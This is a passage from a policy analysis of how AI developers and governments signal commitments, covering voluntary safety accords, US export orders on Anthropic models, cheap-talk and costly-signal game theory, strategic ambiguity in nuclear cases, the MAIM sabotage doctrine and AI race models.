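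Investors could sue under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud. They would have to show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, and that they lost money by relying on it. "We have hired an auditor" could support such a claim if it were untrue. Statements about plans carry much less legal risk, because a 1995 law protects many of a listed company's forecasts if they come with adequate warnings. Investors would also struggle to show a loss from a broken promise as minor as a missed committee meeting, since few share prices would fall much over it.

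California has a more specific law, the 2025 frontier AI statute SB 53, which prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. That is little money to these companies, but the attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone bought a share or a subscription because of the statement.

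All of these laws punish false statements more readily than inaction. If a company misses a deadline and admits it, the company has little to fear from any of them, and there may well be nobody who can act against it.

Actual harm can lead to lawsuits. A class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach relies on a California law against unauthorised computer access, and Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. US courts often let lawyers cite industry standards as evidence of what a careful company would have done, so in future cases lawyers could cite the accord against a developer that had signed it and ignored it.

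Congress could make the promises enforceable. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. One signatory has asked for binding rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published two months after the signing, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for AI legislation and argues that much depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

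Trump opposes such laws and could veto them. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. The Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in November, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks this would be hard at current levels of concern, but that narrower measures, such as mandatory incident reporting, might get that many votes.

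### What happened to the 2023 commitments

Several of these companies have made voluntary promises at the White House before. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among seven companies that made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Nvidia and seven others joined that September, and Apple became the 16th signatory in 2024, but xAI never signed.

The companies promised, among other things, to have employees and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, to protect unreleased model weights, to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, and to report publicly on what their models can and can't do. They intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The commitments set no deadlines or penalties. Those that referred to particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, which left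 room for argument about almost every later release.

Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%, close to the overall figure. The published summaries of the 2026 accord don't mention protecting weights, although Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing them from American companies.

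These scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. A company with excellent security that it never described in public would score zero, and careful companies have reason to say little about security. The commitments were vague, so Wang and colleagues had to decide what counted as keeping them, and a stricter or looser rubric would have produced different scores. It may also be unfair to compare a leading developer with a company that mostly builds products on other people's models. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything, since OpenAI might have had outsiders attack its models without White House encouragement.

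Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose, in a form others can verify, how they are meeting their public commitments. Of the four dated promises in the December statement, only the one about the roadmap requires an announcement. A company that hired its auditor, wrote its standards and convened its board committee on time, but told nobody, could still score zero on all three under the 2025 method.

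## How the cases compare, and what rivals and regulators could read from them

A company that keeps a promise without saying so looks to outsiders much like one that has broken it. Competitors, regulators and foreign governments had a similar problem in all six cases, because they could usually see what somebody did but didn't know what the parties had agreed.

| Case | Who signalled, and to whom | Form | What somebody denied | Who paid, and what | How observers reacted |
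|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US officials to Anthropic | Phone calls, then a binding letter | That the order was retaliation | Anthropic lost Fable for 19 days | Nearly 150 people signed a letter against the restrictions |
| GPT-5.6 | Two White House offices to OpenAI | A request, then a reported green light | That OpenAI needed or received permission | OpenAI put off its public launch by 13 days | Some outlets reported an approval anyway |
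| Review framework | The White House to invited developers | A text they could read but not copy | That the government approves releases | Developers face up to 30 days of review per model | A coalition asked for the text, and one group sued for it |
| H200 chips | Chinese officials to buyers and customs agents | Spoken instructions | Nothing; agencies did not answer reporters | Nvidia lost sales, and server prices in China roughly tripled | Nvidia left the chips out of its forecast |
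| Promises to pause | Anthropic and OpenAI to the public | Published policies with exceptions | Nothing outright | OpenAI paused training twice and dropped a release; Anthropic delayed training by at least six weeks | Critics called the promises weak; Anthropic's investors seemed untroubled |
| White House accord | Six companies and the President to the public | A signed page, then dates | Nothing; the text openly lacks legal force | Little so far | Lawyers pointed out that it has no penalties |

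When a government sent the signal, companies made most of the sacrifices. This limits what an outsider can learn about the government, because a sacrifice is evidence about whoever chose to make it. OpenAI's 13-day wait suggests that the company took the officials' wishes seriously. It is much weaker evidence of what those officials would have done if OpenAI had launched on its own schedule, since they gave up almost nothing by making the request.

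The government did lose something by its order against Anthropic, including goodwill abroad. *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, notes that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations. The EU lost that access days later because of the order. A government that knowingly accepts such losses is probably serious, and other developers could reasonably expect similar treatment. But if officials acted in haste and didn't foresee the losses, developers can infer little from them about the government's resolve.

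Readers drew different lessons from the order. Chatham House concluded that the US government was regulating powerful AI in a way it had indicated it wouldn't, and that its changes of course confused markets. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check users' nationality. Some venture capitalists warned that the freeze gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up, according to International Business Times UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. A developer would have improved its classifiers if it thought officials were worried about weak safeguards, but would have started checking users' nationality if it took Lutnick's letter literally.

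Sam Altman's objection was narrower. In late June he wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. So competitors had already heard from OpenAI's chief executive that the government was choosing customers when a White House official said in July that such decisions were up to the companies.

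### Telling deliberate ambiguity from improvisation

If a speaker is vague on purpose, we would expect the vagueness to recur after the speaker has had time to fix it. We would also expect the speaker to gain from the listeners' uncertainty and to refuse to clarify when asked.

None of these signs is strong evidence alone. Almost everyone gains something from being vague, so a benefit proves little unless the speaker could have foreseen it. Repetition may come from habit or a shortage of staff. Refusing to clarify is stronger evidence, because answering usually takes little effort, but a lawyer may have advised against it. Legal caution can produce all three signs at once. An official whose lawyers have told him never to say "approve" will keep using the same evasive words, benefit from them and decline to elaborate. It therefore helps to check whether the vagueness persists where there is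 no legal reason for it.

China's handling of the H200 comes closest to deliberate ambiguity. Officials gave unwritten instructions for most of a year, as they had with the H20. The uncertainty helped them, since a buyer that can't count on Nvidia has a reason to order Huawei's chips as insurance. Legal caution is an unlikely explanation, given Beijing's detailed draft on AI exports. But Chinese ministries often don't answer foreign reporters' questions, so their silence is weaker evidence of deliberate ambiguity than silence from US officials would be.

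The White House deliberately withheld the review framework, even when others asked for it, which makes the framework secret but not necessarily ambiguous. If the text defines a covered model precisely, officials have a clear rule that they are keeping from most of the people it affects. If the definition amounts to "you know what I mean", they are being vague even with the companies they invited.

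With GPT-5.6, officials avoided a direct answer when CNN asked about the request in June, and they repeated their July denial the following week. That looks deliberate, but clause 3(c) of the June order gave them a legal reason to avoid the language of approval. Officials seem to have made the request in reaction to what OpenAI had just shown them. OpenAI said in its statement in MLex's *OpenAI announces 'limited preview' of GPT-5.6 at White House's request* (2026) that it had "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities" to the government.

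The government's treatment of Anthropic in June fits improvisation best. Officials gave several different reasons for the order, whereas a deliberate strategy would more likely have used one vague explanation. Their record of clarifying the order is mixed. Zafar (2026) complains in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the Commerce Department never explained the controls. That is a fair criticism of what it told the public, but government testers did tell Anthropic that its first changes were inadequate, and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler later testified about the order before a House committee.

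Disagreement inside the government may have contributed. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross believed that the Treasury had become too involved, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not shown enough urgency. A White House spokesperson said the two were working closely together. Cairncross and Bessent were the officials who had urged Dario Amodei to withdraw Fable on 12 June. If the friction existed then, Anthropic may have been hearing from two offices with different priorities.

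The accord fits deliberate ambiguity poorly because its signatories became more specific between September and December.

Anthropic and OpenAI clearly benefit from the exceptions in their safety policies, and they have kept exceptions of some kind through several revisions. But they publish those revisions and often explain them, so they seem to want the freedom to use their own judgment more than they want to keep others uncertain.

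An older dispute about Anthropic shows how much harder it is to assess a spoken promise. In the online discussion *Anthropic AI made the right call*, one participant summarises a claim by Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, that Amodei had promised him that Anthropic wouldn't "meaningfully advance the frontier". Senior staff had reportedly given other people a similar impression in private, though nobody had quotes. After Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in 2024, people argued about both what the company had promised and whether the model broke that promise.

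*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Anthropic failed to meet a requirement in a specific section of Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. For some internal deployments, the policy called for the company to publish, within 30 days, a discussion of how the model affected its earlier risk analysis. Anthropic could not deny making this commitment, though part of the argument still depends on interpretation, such as whether giving a model to a small set of outside customers counts as a public deployment.

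### How much a biased speaker can convey

Sometimes a speaker is vague because the audience wouldn't believe anything more precise. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this with an informed sender and a receiver who must act on the sender's report.

Suppose a developer knows how safe its new model is, *θ*, on a scale from 0 (very dangerous) to 1 (very safe). A regulator knows only that every value of *θ* is equally likely. The developer can say anything about the model without penalty, and the regulator then decides how widely the developer may release it, *a*, also on a scale from 0 to 1. The regulator wants *a* to match *θ*, so its loss is (*a* − *θ*)². The developer wants a somewhat wider release, so its loss is (*a* − *θ* − *b*)², where *b* is the gap between their preferences.

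If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would exaggerate by *b* whenever the scale allowed it. The regulator would expect this and stop believing them. The regulator can still believe a coarser report, in which the developer gives only the range that *θ* falls in. The regulator then chooses the middle of that range.

The developer has no reason to name the wrong range only if, when its model is exactly on a boundary, it is indifferent between the two neighbouring reports. Its preferred release, *θ* + *b*, must then be halfway between the middles of the two ranges, which makes each range 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the lowest range has length *x*, then *N* ranges have a combined length of *Nx* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *x* must be positive, *N* distinguishable messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

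| Gap *b* | Most messages possible | Ranges they describe | Fall in the regulator's average loss, compared with no talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.13; 0.13 to 0.47; 0.47 to 1 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 to 0.1; 0.1 to 1 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 to 1 | None |

With *b* = 0.05, three messages give 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, which is below 1, but four give 1.2. With *b* = 0.2, two messages give 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is split evenly between the two ranges, so the lower one runs from 0 to 0.1. A developer at the 0.1 boundary would like a release of 0.3, which is equally far from the regulator's two possible choices, 0.05 and 0.55. With *b* = 0.3, even two messages give 1.2, so talk conveys nothing, as with any gap of 0.25 or more.

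The ranges also differ in width. When *b* is 0.2, a developer that reports the lower range tells the regulator quite precisely that its model is dangerous, while one that reports the upper range says only that its model isn't in the worst tenth. A statement against the speaker's interest therefore deserves more weight. OpenAI made such a statement when it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold, whereas almost any developer that wants to launch would be expected to say that its safeguards are sufficient.

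These figures are upper limits. According to Columbia University's lecture notes on the model, an equilibrium also exists for every smaller number of messages, down to one, so a regulator and a developer with similar aims can still end up ignoring each other. Yet Sobel and Crawford show that, under some further assumptions, both sides on average prefer the equilibrium with the most messages. In this model, the speaker gains nothing from vagueness as such. This is another reason not to infer a strategy from an imprecise statement, because a more exact one might not have convinced anybody.

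Governments usually have more than one listener. *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) extended the model to cover this and found that a speaker can sometimes inform listeners publicly when it could not do so privately. Suppose an official wants to sound relaxed to the AI industry and strict to security-minded members of Congress. If he exaggerates in public to please one, he displeases the other, so both have more reason to believe him. The paper also found that a speaker can sometimes convey the most by combining public and private messages. This supports both publishing a review framework and keeping confidential talks with each developer.

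The July denial about GPT-5.6 may have been even less informative than talk in the basic model, because officials had a reason to avoid the appearance of licensing whether or not they had in practice approved the release. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture on cheap talk covers speakers whose preferences, like these officials', don't depend on the truth. Such speakers can inform a listener only if they are indifferent among all the messages they might send. An official who would much rather deny an approval than admit one is not indifferent, so a listener should learn little from the denial.

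Such speakers might have to pay to be believed. Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* discusses an extension by Austen-Smith and Banks in which the sender can also destroy some of its own wealth, at the same cost whatever it knows. In the example above, a developer that burns 2*bθ* reveals exactly how safe its model is, because only a developer with a safer model would gain by burning more. With *b* = 0.3, the average burn is 0.3 and the developer's total average loss is 0.39. If it burned nothing and the regulator chose the middle of the scale, its average loss would be about 0.17. So a developer may be able to prove what it knows and still prefer that nobody expect proof.

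### *Decoding Intentions* and two early releases

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 CSET brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, examines costly signals in AI policy. It defines them as statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it backs down or fails to deliver. That definition fits tied hands better than sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it keeps its word.

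The brief uses the same four types as Quek and finds examples of each in AI policy. A government can tie its hands by voting for a position in an international body. Licensing and registration requirements for algorithms count as sunk costs. Tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres are an installment cost, because someone has to keep running them. Investment in models that are easier to interpret is a reducible cost.

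Imbrie and his colleagues compared how OpenAI and Anthropic released their early language models. In March 2023 OpenAI published a "system card" with GPT-4, describing the model's risks and the company's efforts to reduce them. They considered the card less successful as a general sign of commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. That launch also appeared to have set off "frantic corner-cutting" among competitors. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. Imbrie and his colleagues treated the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost, which made its commitment to safety more credible.

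Waiting probably did hurt Anthropic. Amodei later said on a podcast that the company had Claude before ChatGPT came out and lost its lead in consumer AI by not releasing it, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. His account flatters the company, but Anthropic did enter the consumer market late.

However, the strength of a signal depends on how much its sender expected to give up at the time. Few people in 2022 foresaw how popular chatbots would become, so Anthropic may have thought it was giving up much less than it did. Most competitors also didn't know that Anthropic had a chatbot to withhold, so they couldn't learn anything from the delay. The label "installment cost" is a loose fit too, because a company can end the losses from a delay at any time by launching.

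Toner was on OpenAI's board when the brief appeared. This gives some readers reason to suspect that a private quarrel motivated its criticism of OpenAI, but the criticism also went against her interests as a board member, so it ought to carry more weight.

A more general objection is that a company may delay a model for commercial or technical reasons. It may lack the computing power to serve more customers, or the product may not be ready. In 2022 Anthropic was a young company, and caution may have been only one of its reasons to wait.

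The same doubt arose in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer had judged a system too dangerous to release since OpenAI temporarily withheld GPT-2 in 2019. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports that, the week Anthropic withheld Mythos, OpenAI told some of its investors in a note that its computing capacity gave it an advantage over Anthropic. The note cited the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who had suggested that a computing shortage might have influenced the decision to limit Mythos, according to a copy of the story in The Edge Singapore.

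OpenAI had an obvious interest in this explanation, since it made a rival's restraint look like weakness. But the explanation had some basis, because Anthropic had struggled to keep its services online as demand surged. When Fable returned to the public in July, subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, International Business Times UK reported, which suggests that computing power for the newest models was still scarce.

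After trying Fable, Thompson accepted in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that the models were better at finding and exploiting security flaws and that the cautious roll-out of Mythos was justified. This doesn't refute his earlier suggestion about a shortage of computing power, since a company can have both a dangerous model and too few processors. Anthropic's choice of customers is more informative, because a company short only of computing power could have raised prices or sold access to the highest bidders. Anthropic instead chose organisations that could find and fix flaws in important software, which fits a concern about misuse better.

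Delays are even harder to interpret when the parties contradict each other. *Decoding Intentions* points out that several signals sent at once can strengthen or undermine one another, and that compatible messages from a government and a company can make a commitment more credible. OpenAI and the White House gave conflicting accounts of who controlled the release of GPT-5.6, so a regulator in another country couldn't easily tell whether the 13 days reflected OpenAI's caution or American pressure.

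### Estimating whether an informal veto exists

A rival developer could combine these clues using Bayes' rule, which describes how new evidence should change the probability of a claim. Suppose the developer wants to know whether US officials hold an informal veto, meaning they would punish or stop a company that launched a model against their wishes. The figures below are invented.

The rival starts by giving the veto a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7. It then sees another company accept a costly delay, which it considers eight times as likely if the veto exists (perhaps 80%, against 10% if it doesn't). Multiplying the odds by eight gives 24 to 7, or about 77%. Next, an official denies that the company needed any permission. The rival thought such a denial 90% likely if there was a veto and 95% likely if there wasn't, so it multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.95, which lowers its estimate only to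 about 76%.

| What changes in the example | Belief in a veto after the delay | After the denial |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 76% |
| The rival starts at 10% | 47% | 46% |
| The rival starts at 60% | 92% | 92% |
| The delay is only twice as likely under a veto | 46% | 45% |
| Officials with a veto would deny it only 20% of the time | 77% | 42% |

The starting belief makes a large difference, so two sensible observers can read the same events and still disagree. A developer that watched Anthropic lose its models in June might start at 60%, while a foreign regulator who took the executive order's language at face value might start at 10%. The developer has already used the June order to set its starting belief, so it should not count the order again as new evidence. News reports can also be double-counted, since several stories about a green light may all come from one source.

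If 40% of comparable launches would have started small anyway for commercial or technical reasons, a delay is only twice as likely under a veto as without one, rather than eight times, and the rival should put the chance of a veto slightly below even. OpenAI confirmed that officials had asked for the limited start of GPT-5.6, so technical trouble isn't the main alternative explanation in that case. But a company might also wait two weeks because it values good relations with the government, without expecting any punishment. If many companies would do that, the delay would be weaker evidence of a veto.

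The denial is informative only if officials with a veto would usually admit to having one. An administration can make this more believable by admitting other inconvenient truths. If the White House had plainly confirmed its request when CNN asked in June, its denial in July would have been more credible.

The rival would have much stronger evidence if a developer refused a request, launched anyway and suffered no consequences. If the rival thought this had a 5% chance of happening under a veto and a 90% chance without one, seeing it once would cut its estimate of the probability of a veto from 76% to about 15%.

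## Whether ambiguity restrains or provokes rival states

A company that wrongly concludes officials hold an informal veto may lose a few weeks of sales. Governments can make far more serious mistakes about each other, and they used ambiguity for military purposes long before AI.

Ambiguity may restrain a rival by making it plan for a strong response that nobody has threatened. The government that keeps its commitment ambiguous stays free to decide whether to act, and the rival can hold back without appearing to give in. But planning for the worst can also mean building more weapons or striking first. A rival that doubts the implied limit is real may cross it to find out.

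### Israel, Iraq and Taiwan

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, though most outside experts believe it does. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) cites a description of this policy as a way to deter attackers without the sanctions or regional arms race that an acknowledged arsenal might bring. The policy also spares the United States from having to penalise Israel under US anti-proliferation laws.

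A state's silence can also help its rival back down. In 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in Syria that US officials later identified as a nuclear reactor. Israel did not admit to the raid until 2018. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, called the building an unused military site and did not retaliate. Holding back would have been harder for him if Israel had boasted about the attack.

Iraq shows the opposite danger. Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and Baliga and Sjöström think he was deliberately ambiguous in both periods. When he told his inner circle that Iraq no longer had any, he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies. The United States invaded in 2003 and gave those weapons as its main public reason. Iraq had readmitted inspectors a few months earlier, but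 by then many American officials did not believe its denials.

*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, an article in the Journal of Theoretical Politics, models a country facing one adversary that would attack if the country were weak and another that would strike first if it were becoming strong. Whether staying ambiguous is an equilibrium depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is.

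The United States is open about its weapons but does not say whether it would fight if China invaded Taiwan. It hopes this ambiguity will discourage both an invasion by Beijing and a declaration of independence by Taipei. President Biden said several times that he would defend Taiwan, and each time the White House said the policy had not changed. President Trump said in May 2026 that when Xi Jinping asked him directly, he answered "I do not talk about that". According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Trump told Xi at their November meeting that the United States does not support Taiwan independence. Beijing still cannot tell from that statement what he would do in a war.

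China has not invaded Taiwan, but this is weak evidence that ambiguity restrains rivals, because for decades China probably lacked the forces to succeed. Israel's suspected nuclear arsenal did not stop Egypt and Syria from attacking Israeli-held territory in 1973. The nuclear cases also differ from AI because everyone knew roughly what a nuclear weapon could do. A government that hears about an unreleased AI model has to guess both whether the model exists and what it can do.

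### How inspections can encourage a country to arm

Baliga and Sjöström argue that ambiguity about weapons can make even the stronger country better off. In their model, a big power, A, has advanced weapons and a small power, B, has none. Events then follow in this order:

1. A privately learns how much it would gain by attacking. B privately learns whether it is "normal" or, with a small probability, "crazy", meaning that it might, for instance, share weapons with terrorists.
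2. A can send B a message that costs nothing.
3. B decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail.
4. B learns the result and decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes and cost little.
5. A decides whether to attack.

A may be a dove, which doesn't want to attack, or a hawk, which attacks even if B is armed. It may also be an opportunist, which attacks if it knows that B is unarmed but is deterred if B is normal and armed.

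Suppose, using invented figures, that A has a 50% chance of being a dove, a 42% chance of being an opportunist and an 8% chance of being a hawk. B loses 100 if attacked, and having weapons reduces that loss by 80. The programme costs 16 and has a 50% chance of working.

If inspectors always reveal the truth, an unarmed B can expect an attack from opportunists and hawks and loses 50 on average. An armed B can expect an attack only from hawks and loses 1.6 on average. Weapons are therefore worth 48.4 to B, and a programme with an even chance of success is worth 24.2. That is well above the programme's cost, so B always tries to arm.

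Without inspections, A can't see whether B is armed, so a successful programme reduces the damage from an attack but doesn't change the chance of one. When that chance is 40%, the programme is worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 80 = 16, which equals its cost, so a normal B is indifferent between trying to arm and not trying. In equilibrium, it tries just often enough to keep the chance of attack at 40%. A crazy B always tries to arm.

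In the ambiguous equilibrium, a B that has succeeded in acquiring weapons doesn't reveal them, even to scare off the opportunists, because A would take the revelation as a sign that B is crazy and become more likely to attack.

Hawks and doves in charge of A never lose from the ambiguity, because they would act the same way whatever the inspectors found, and B may be less likely to arm. Opportunists lose information they would use to decide when to attack, so they all prefer ambiguity only if weapons are expensive enough for it to prevent a good deal of arming. B gains when it is unarmed and an opportunist hesitates, but loses when it is armed and an opportunist attacks by mistake.

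Baliga and Sjöström also find an equilibrium in which opportunists demand inspections and both hawks and doves send a conciliatory message. The demand makes B more likely to arm. This equilibrium exists only if hawks are not too common, because otherwise B would arm even after a conciliatory message.

The argument depends on A, the big power, being unable to promise that it will leave an unarmed B alone. It also depends on the price of weapons, because B arms regardless if they are too cheap. If they are so expensive that B would stay unarmed even when A could see whether it was armed, the usual view is correct and A should want inspections.

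### A model withheld from the public but given to a government

The United States resembles the big power in that model, so the small power's reason for ambiguity doesn't automatically apply to it. Rivals mostly fear its strength. If a developer withholds a model with exceptional hacking skills from the public but gives it to the US government, officials in Beijing will see the restriction and have to guess at its purpose.

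| What a rival could look for | If the restriction protects the public | If it reserves an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Who else gets the model | People who maintain important software, including some abroad | Mainly military and intelligence agencies and their contractors |
| What happens to the flaws it finds | Software makers receive them and publish fixes | Few fixes appear |
| When the restriction ends | After defenders have had time to repair their systems | After rivals have built something similar |

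Anthropic's early choice of partners for Mythos fits the protective explanation fairly well, though the September request to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them fits it less well. The two purposes are compatible, because an intelligence agency can report most of the flaws it finds and keep a few for its own use, and a foreign government would see only the repairs.

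Beijing may also see little difference between an American company and the American state. Patell and Guest cite research on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The research found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of US power. Since then the US government has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million, which makes that view easier to hold.

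Chinese officials already object to selective arrangements in AI. On 16 November 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that countries shouldn't form closed and exclusive circles in AI, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). She was answering a question about a supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, but the complaint would apply easily to a list of trusted partners with access to a withheld model.

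A withheld model might make Beijing more cautious about attacking American networks, since it couldn't be sure how the United States would retaliate. This effect is probably small, because the NSA was already a formidable hacking agency. Beijing's incentive to catch up is likely to be stronger. It can repair its own systems, which harms nobody, or steal the model's weights and speed up its own programme. It would have reason to do all three even if it thought the model was more likely to have been withheld for protective reasons, because being wrong would be so damaging.

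### How a government could show restraint

Patell and Guest look for ways to make the promise that the big power in Baliga and Sjöström's model cannot make. Patell and Guest's version is a promise not to use AI to threaten other countries' survival, which they call "trampling".

The two ways to convince an adversary are a costly signal and what they call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that would make trampling difficult or impossible for the United States. Their practical options include diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set how a model should behave, and using hardware to prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities. They also consider changes to personnel, internal rules on using AI, special access programmes and war powers. They list escrow mechanisms, "active shields" and automatic degradation separately, among speculative ideas,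 some of which need technology that doesn't yet exist.

They concede that these measures might also fail for reasons besides the size of the temptation or a change of government. AI could make the country so rich that penalties that seem large today would become trivial. Sincere leaders might become more aggressive as dominance came within reach. American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, particularly if the country benefited. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a country that had been overpowered might not get the chance.

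Patell and Guest think their measures would probably not fully reassure an adversary that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. A less certain adversary would need less reassurance, and if it also expected to catch up, the United States would have to show restraint only until then.

Uncertainty can make it easier to reassure an adversary, but only if the adversary still takes a harmless explanation seriously. An unexplained restriction on a powerful model would make such an explanation harder to believe. The US government could help by stating why it has a model, even if it says little about what the model can do.

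Patell and Guest argue that the United States would benefit from reassuring an adversary, even though some readers may see this as a concession, because a war with another major power would be very damaging even to the winner. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

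### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, expect a state that sees a rival making a dash for AI dominance to sabotage the attempt. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

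Under MAIM, a state could start by spying, then launch covert cyberattacks to spoil a rival's training run. If these failed, it could openly attack power supplies or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. Because each government would know that the others could do this, none would try to dominate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states can already sabotage each other's AI projects well enough for this deterrent to exist. They suggest that governments keep it stable by making the steps of escalation clear, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals learn enough about AI projects to avoid needless attacks.

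It is much less clear what would trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is a single, unmistakable event, but AI progress consists of many small steps, most of them inside private companies. One possible red line is the point at which AI systems do AI research by themselves, with each generation quickly building the next. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence would need clearer and earlier limits than this.

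Events since then support his criticism. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice in 2026, and METR, which saw evidence from inside the company, often found several plausible ways to interpret it. A foreign intelligence service would find the question harder to settle.

A defender of MAIM could argue that a vague limit makes states keep well away from it, as American policy on Taiwan is meant to do, but this works only if they know which actions would bring them closer to the limit. A threat also has to leave a country safe if it complies. A government that couldn't tell which training runs its rival would tolerate might conclude that sabotage was coming anyway, and hide or defend its data centres instead of slowing down.

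Estimates of how likely a preventive conflict is vary widely, and Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. If such a conflict is unlikely, the threat of sabotage deters little, but an ambiguous red line is also less likely to start a war. MAIM is therefore most credible when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

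MAIM requires governments to know a good deal about each other's progress. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) gives a reason to worry about that knowledge. In the paper's model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *x*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *x* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that affects everyone.

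A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, the team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

If two competing teams have capabilities equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's, extra safety makes victory more valuable but less likely. These effects balance when both teams choose a safety level of *s* = 1/(2*e*), or full safety if that figure is above 1.

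Now suppose both teams know that one leads by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its rival can win only by accepting a level below *s* − Δ. This is worth doing if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, the value to the rival of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore be no safer than Δ/*e* without inviting its rival to overtake it. Averaging over all possible gaps gives these risks of disaster:

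| Enmity *e* | Neither team knows any capabilities | Both teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

With *e* = 1, a leader that is known to be 0.9 ahead takes almost every precaution, and one that is known to be 0.1 ahead takes almost none. Knowing the gap therefore makes a lopsided race safer and a close one more dangerous. It raises the risk on average because close races are more common, with a gap below 0.5 three times out of four. If each team knows only its own capability, the average risk at *e* = 1 is also 67%, so even that knowledge can raise the risk.

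This result depends on strong assumptions: there is one winner, precautions always slow a team down, and teams choose their safety level once, without seeing or negotiating over anyone else's. Real developers can watch each other over several years and change course, and they might use what they learn to agree on a slower pace.

The model also gives no reason to avoid learning how other teams make their systems safe. Developers already reveal much of their capability by publishing test results and selling their products, so a government would have trouble restoring the ignorance about capability that helps in the model. A government could still share methods of testing and containing AI systems without revealing how far ahead it is.

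### One US–China dialogue with two names

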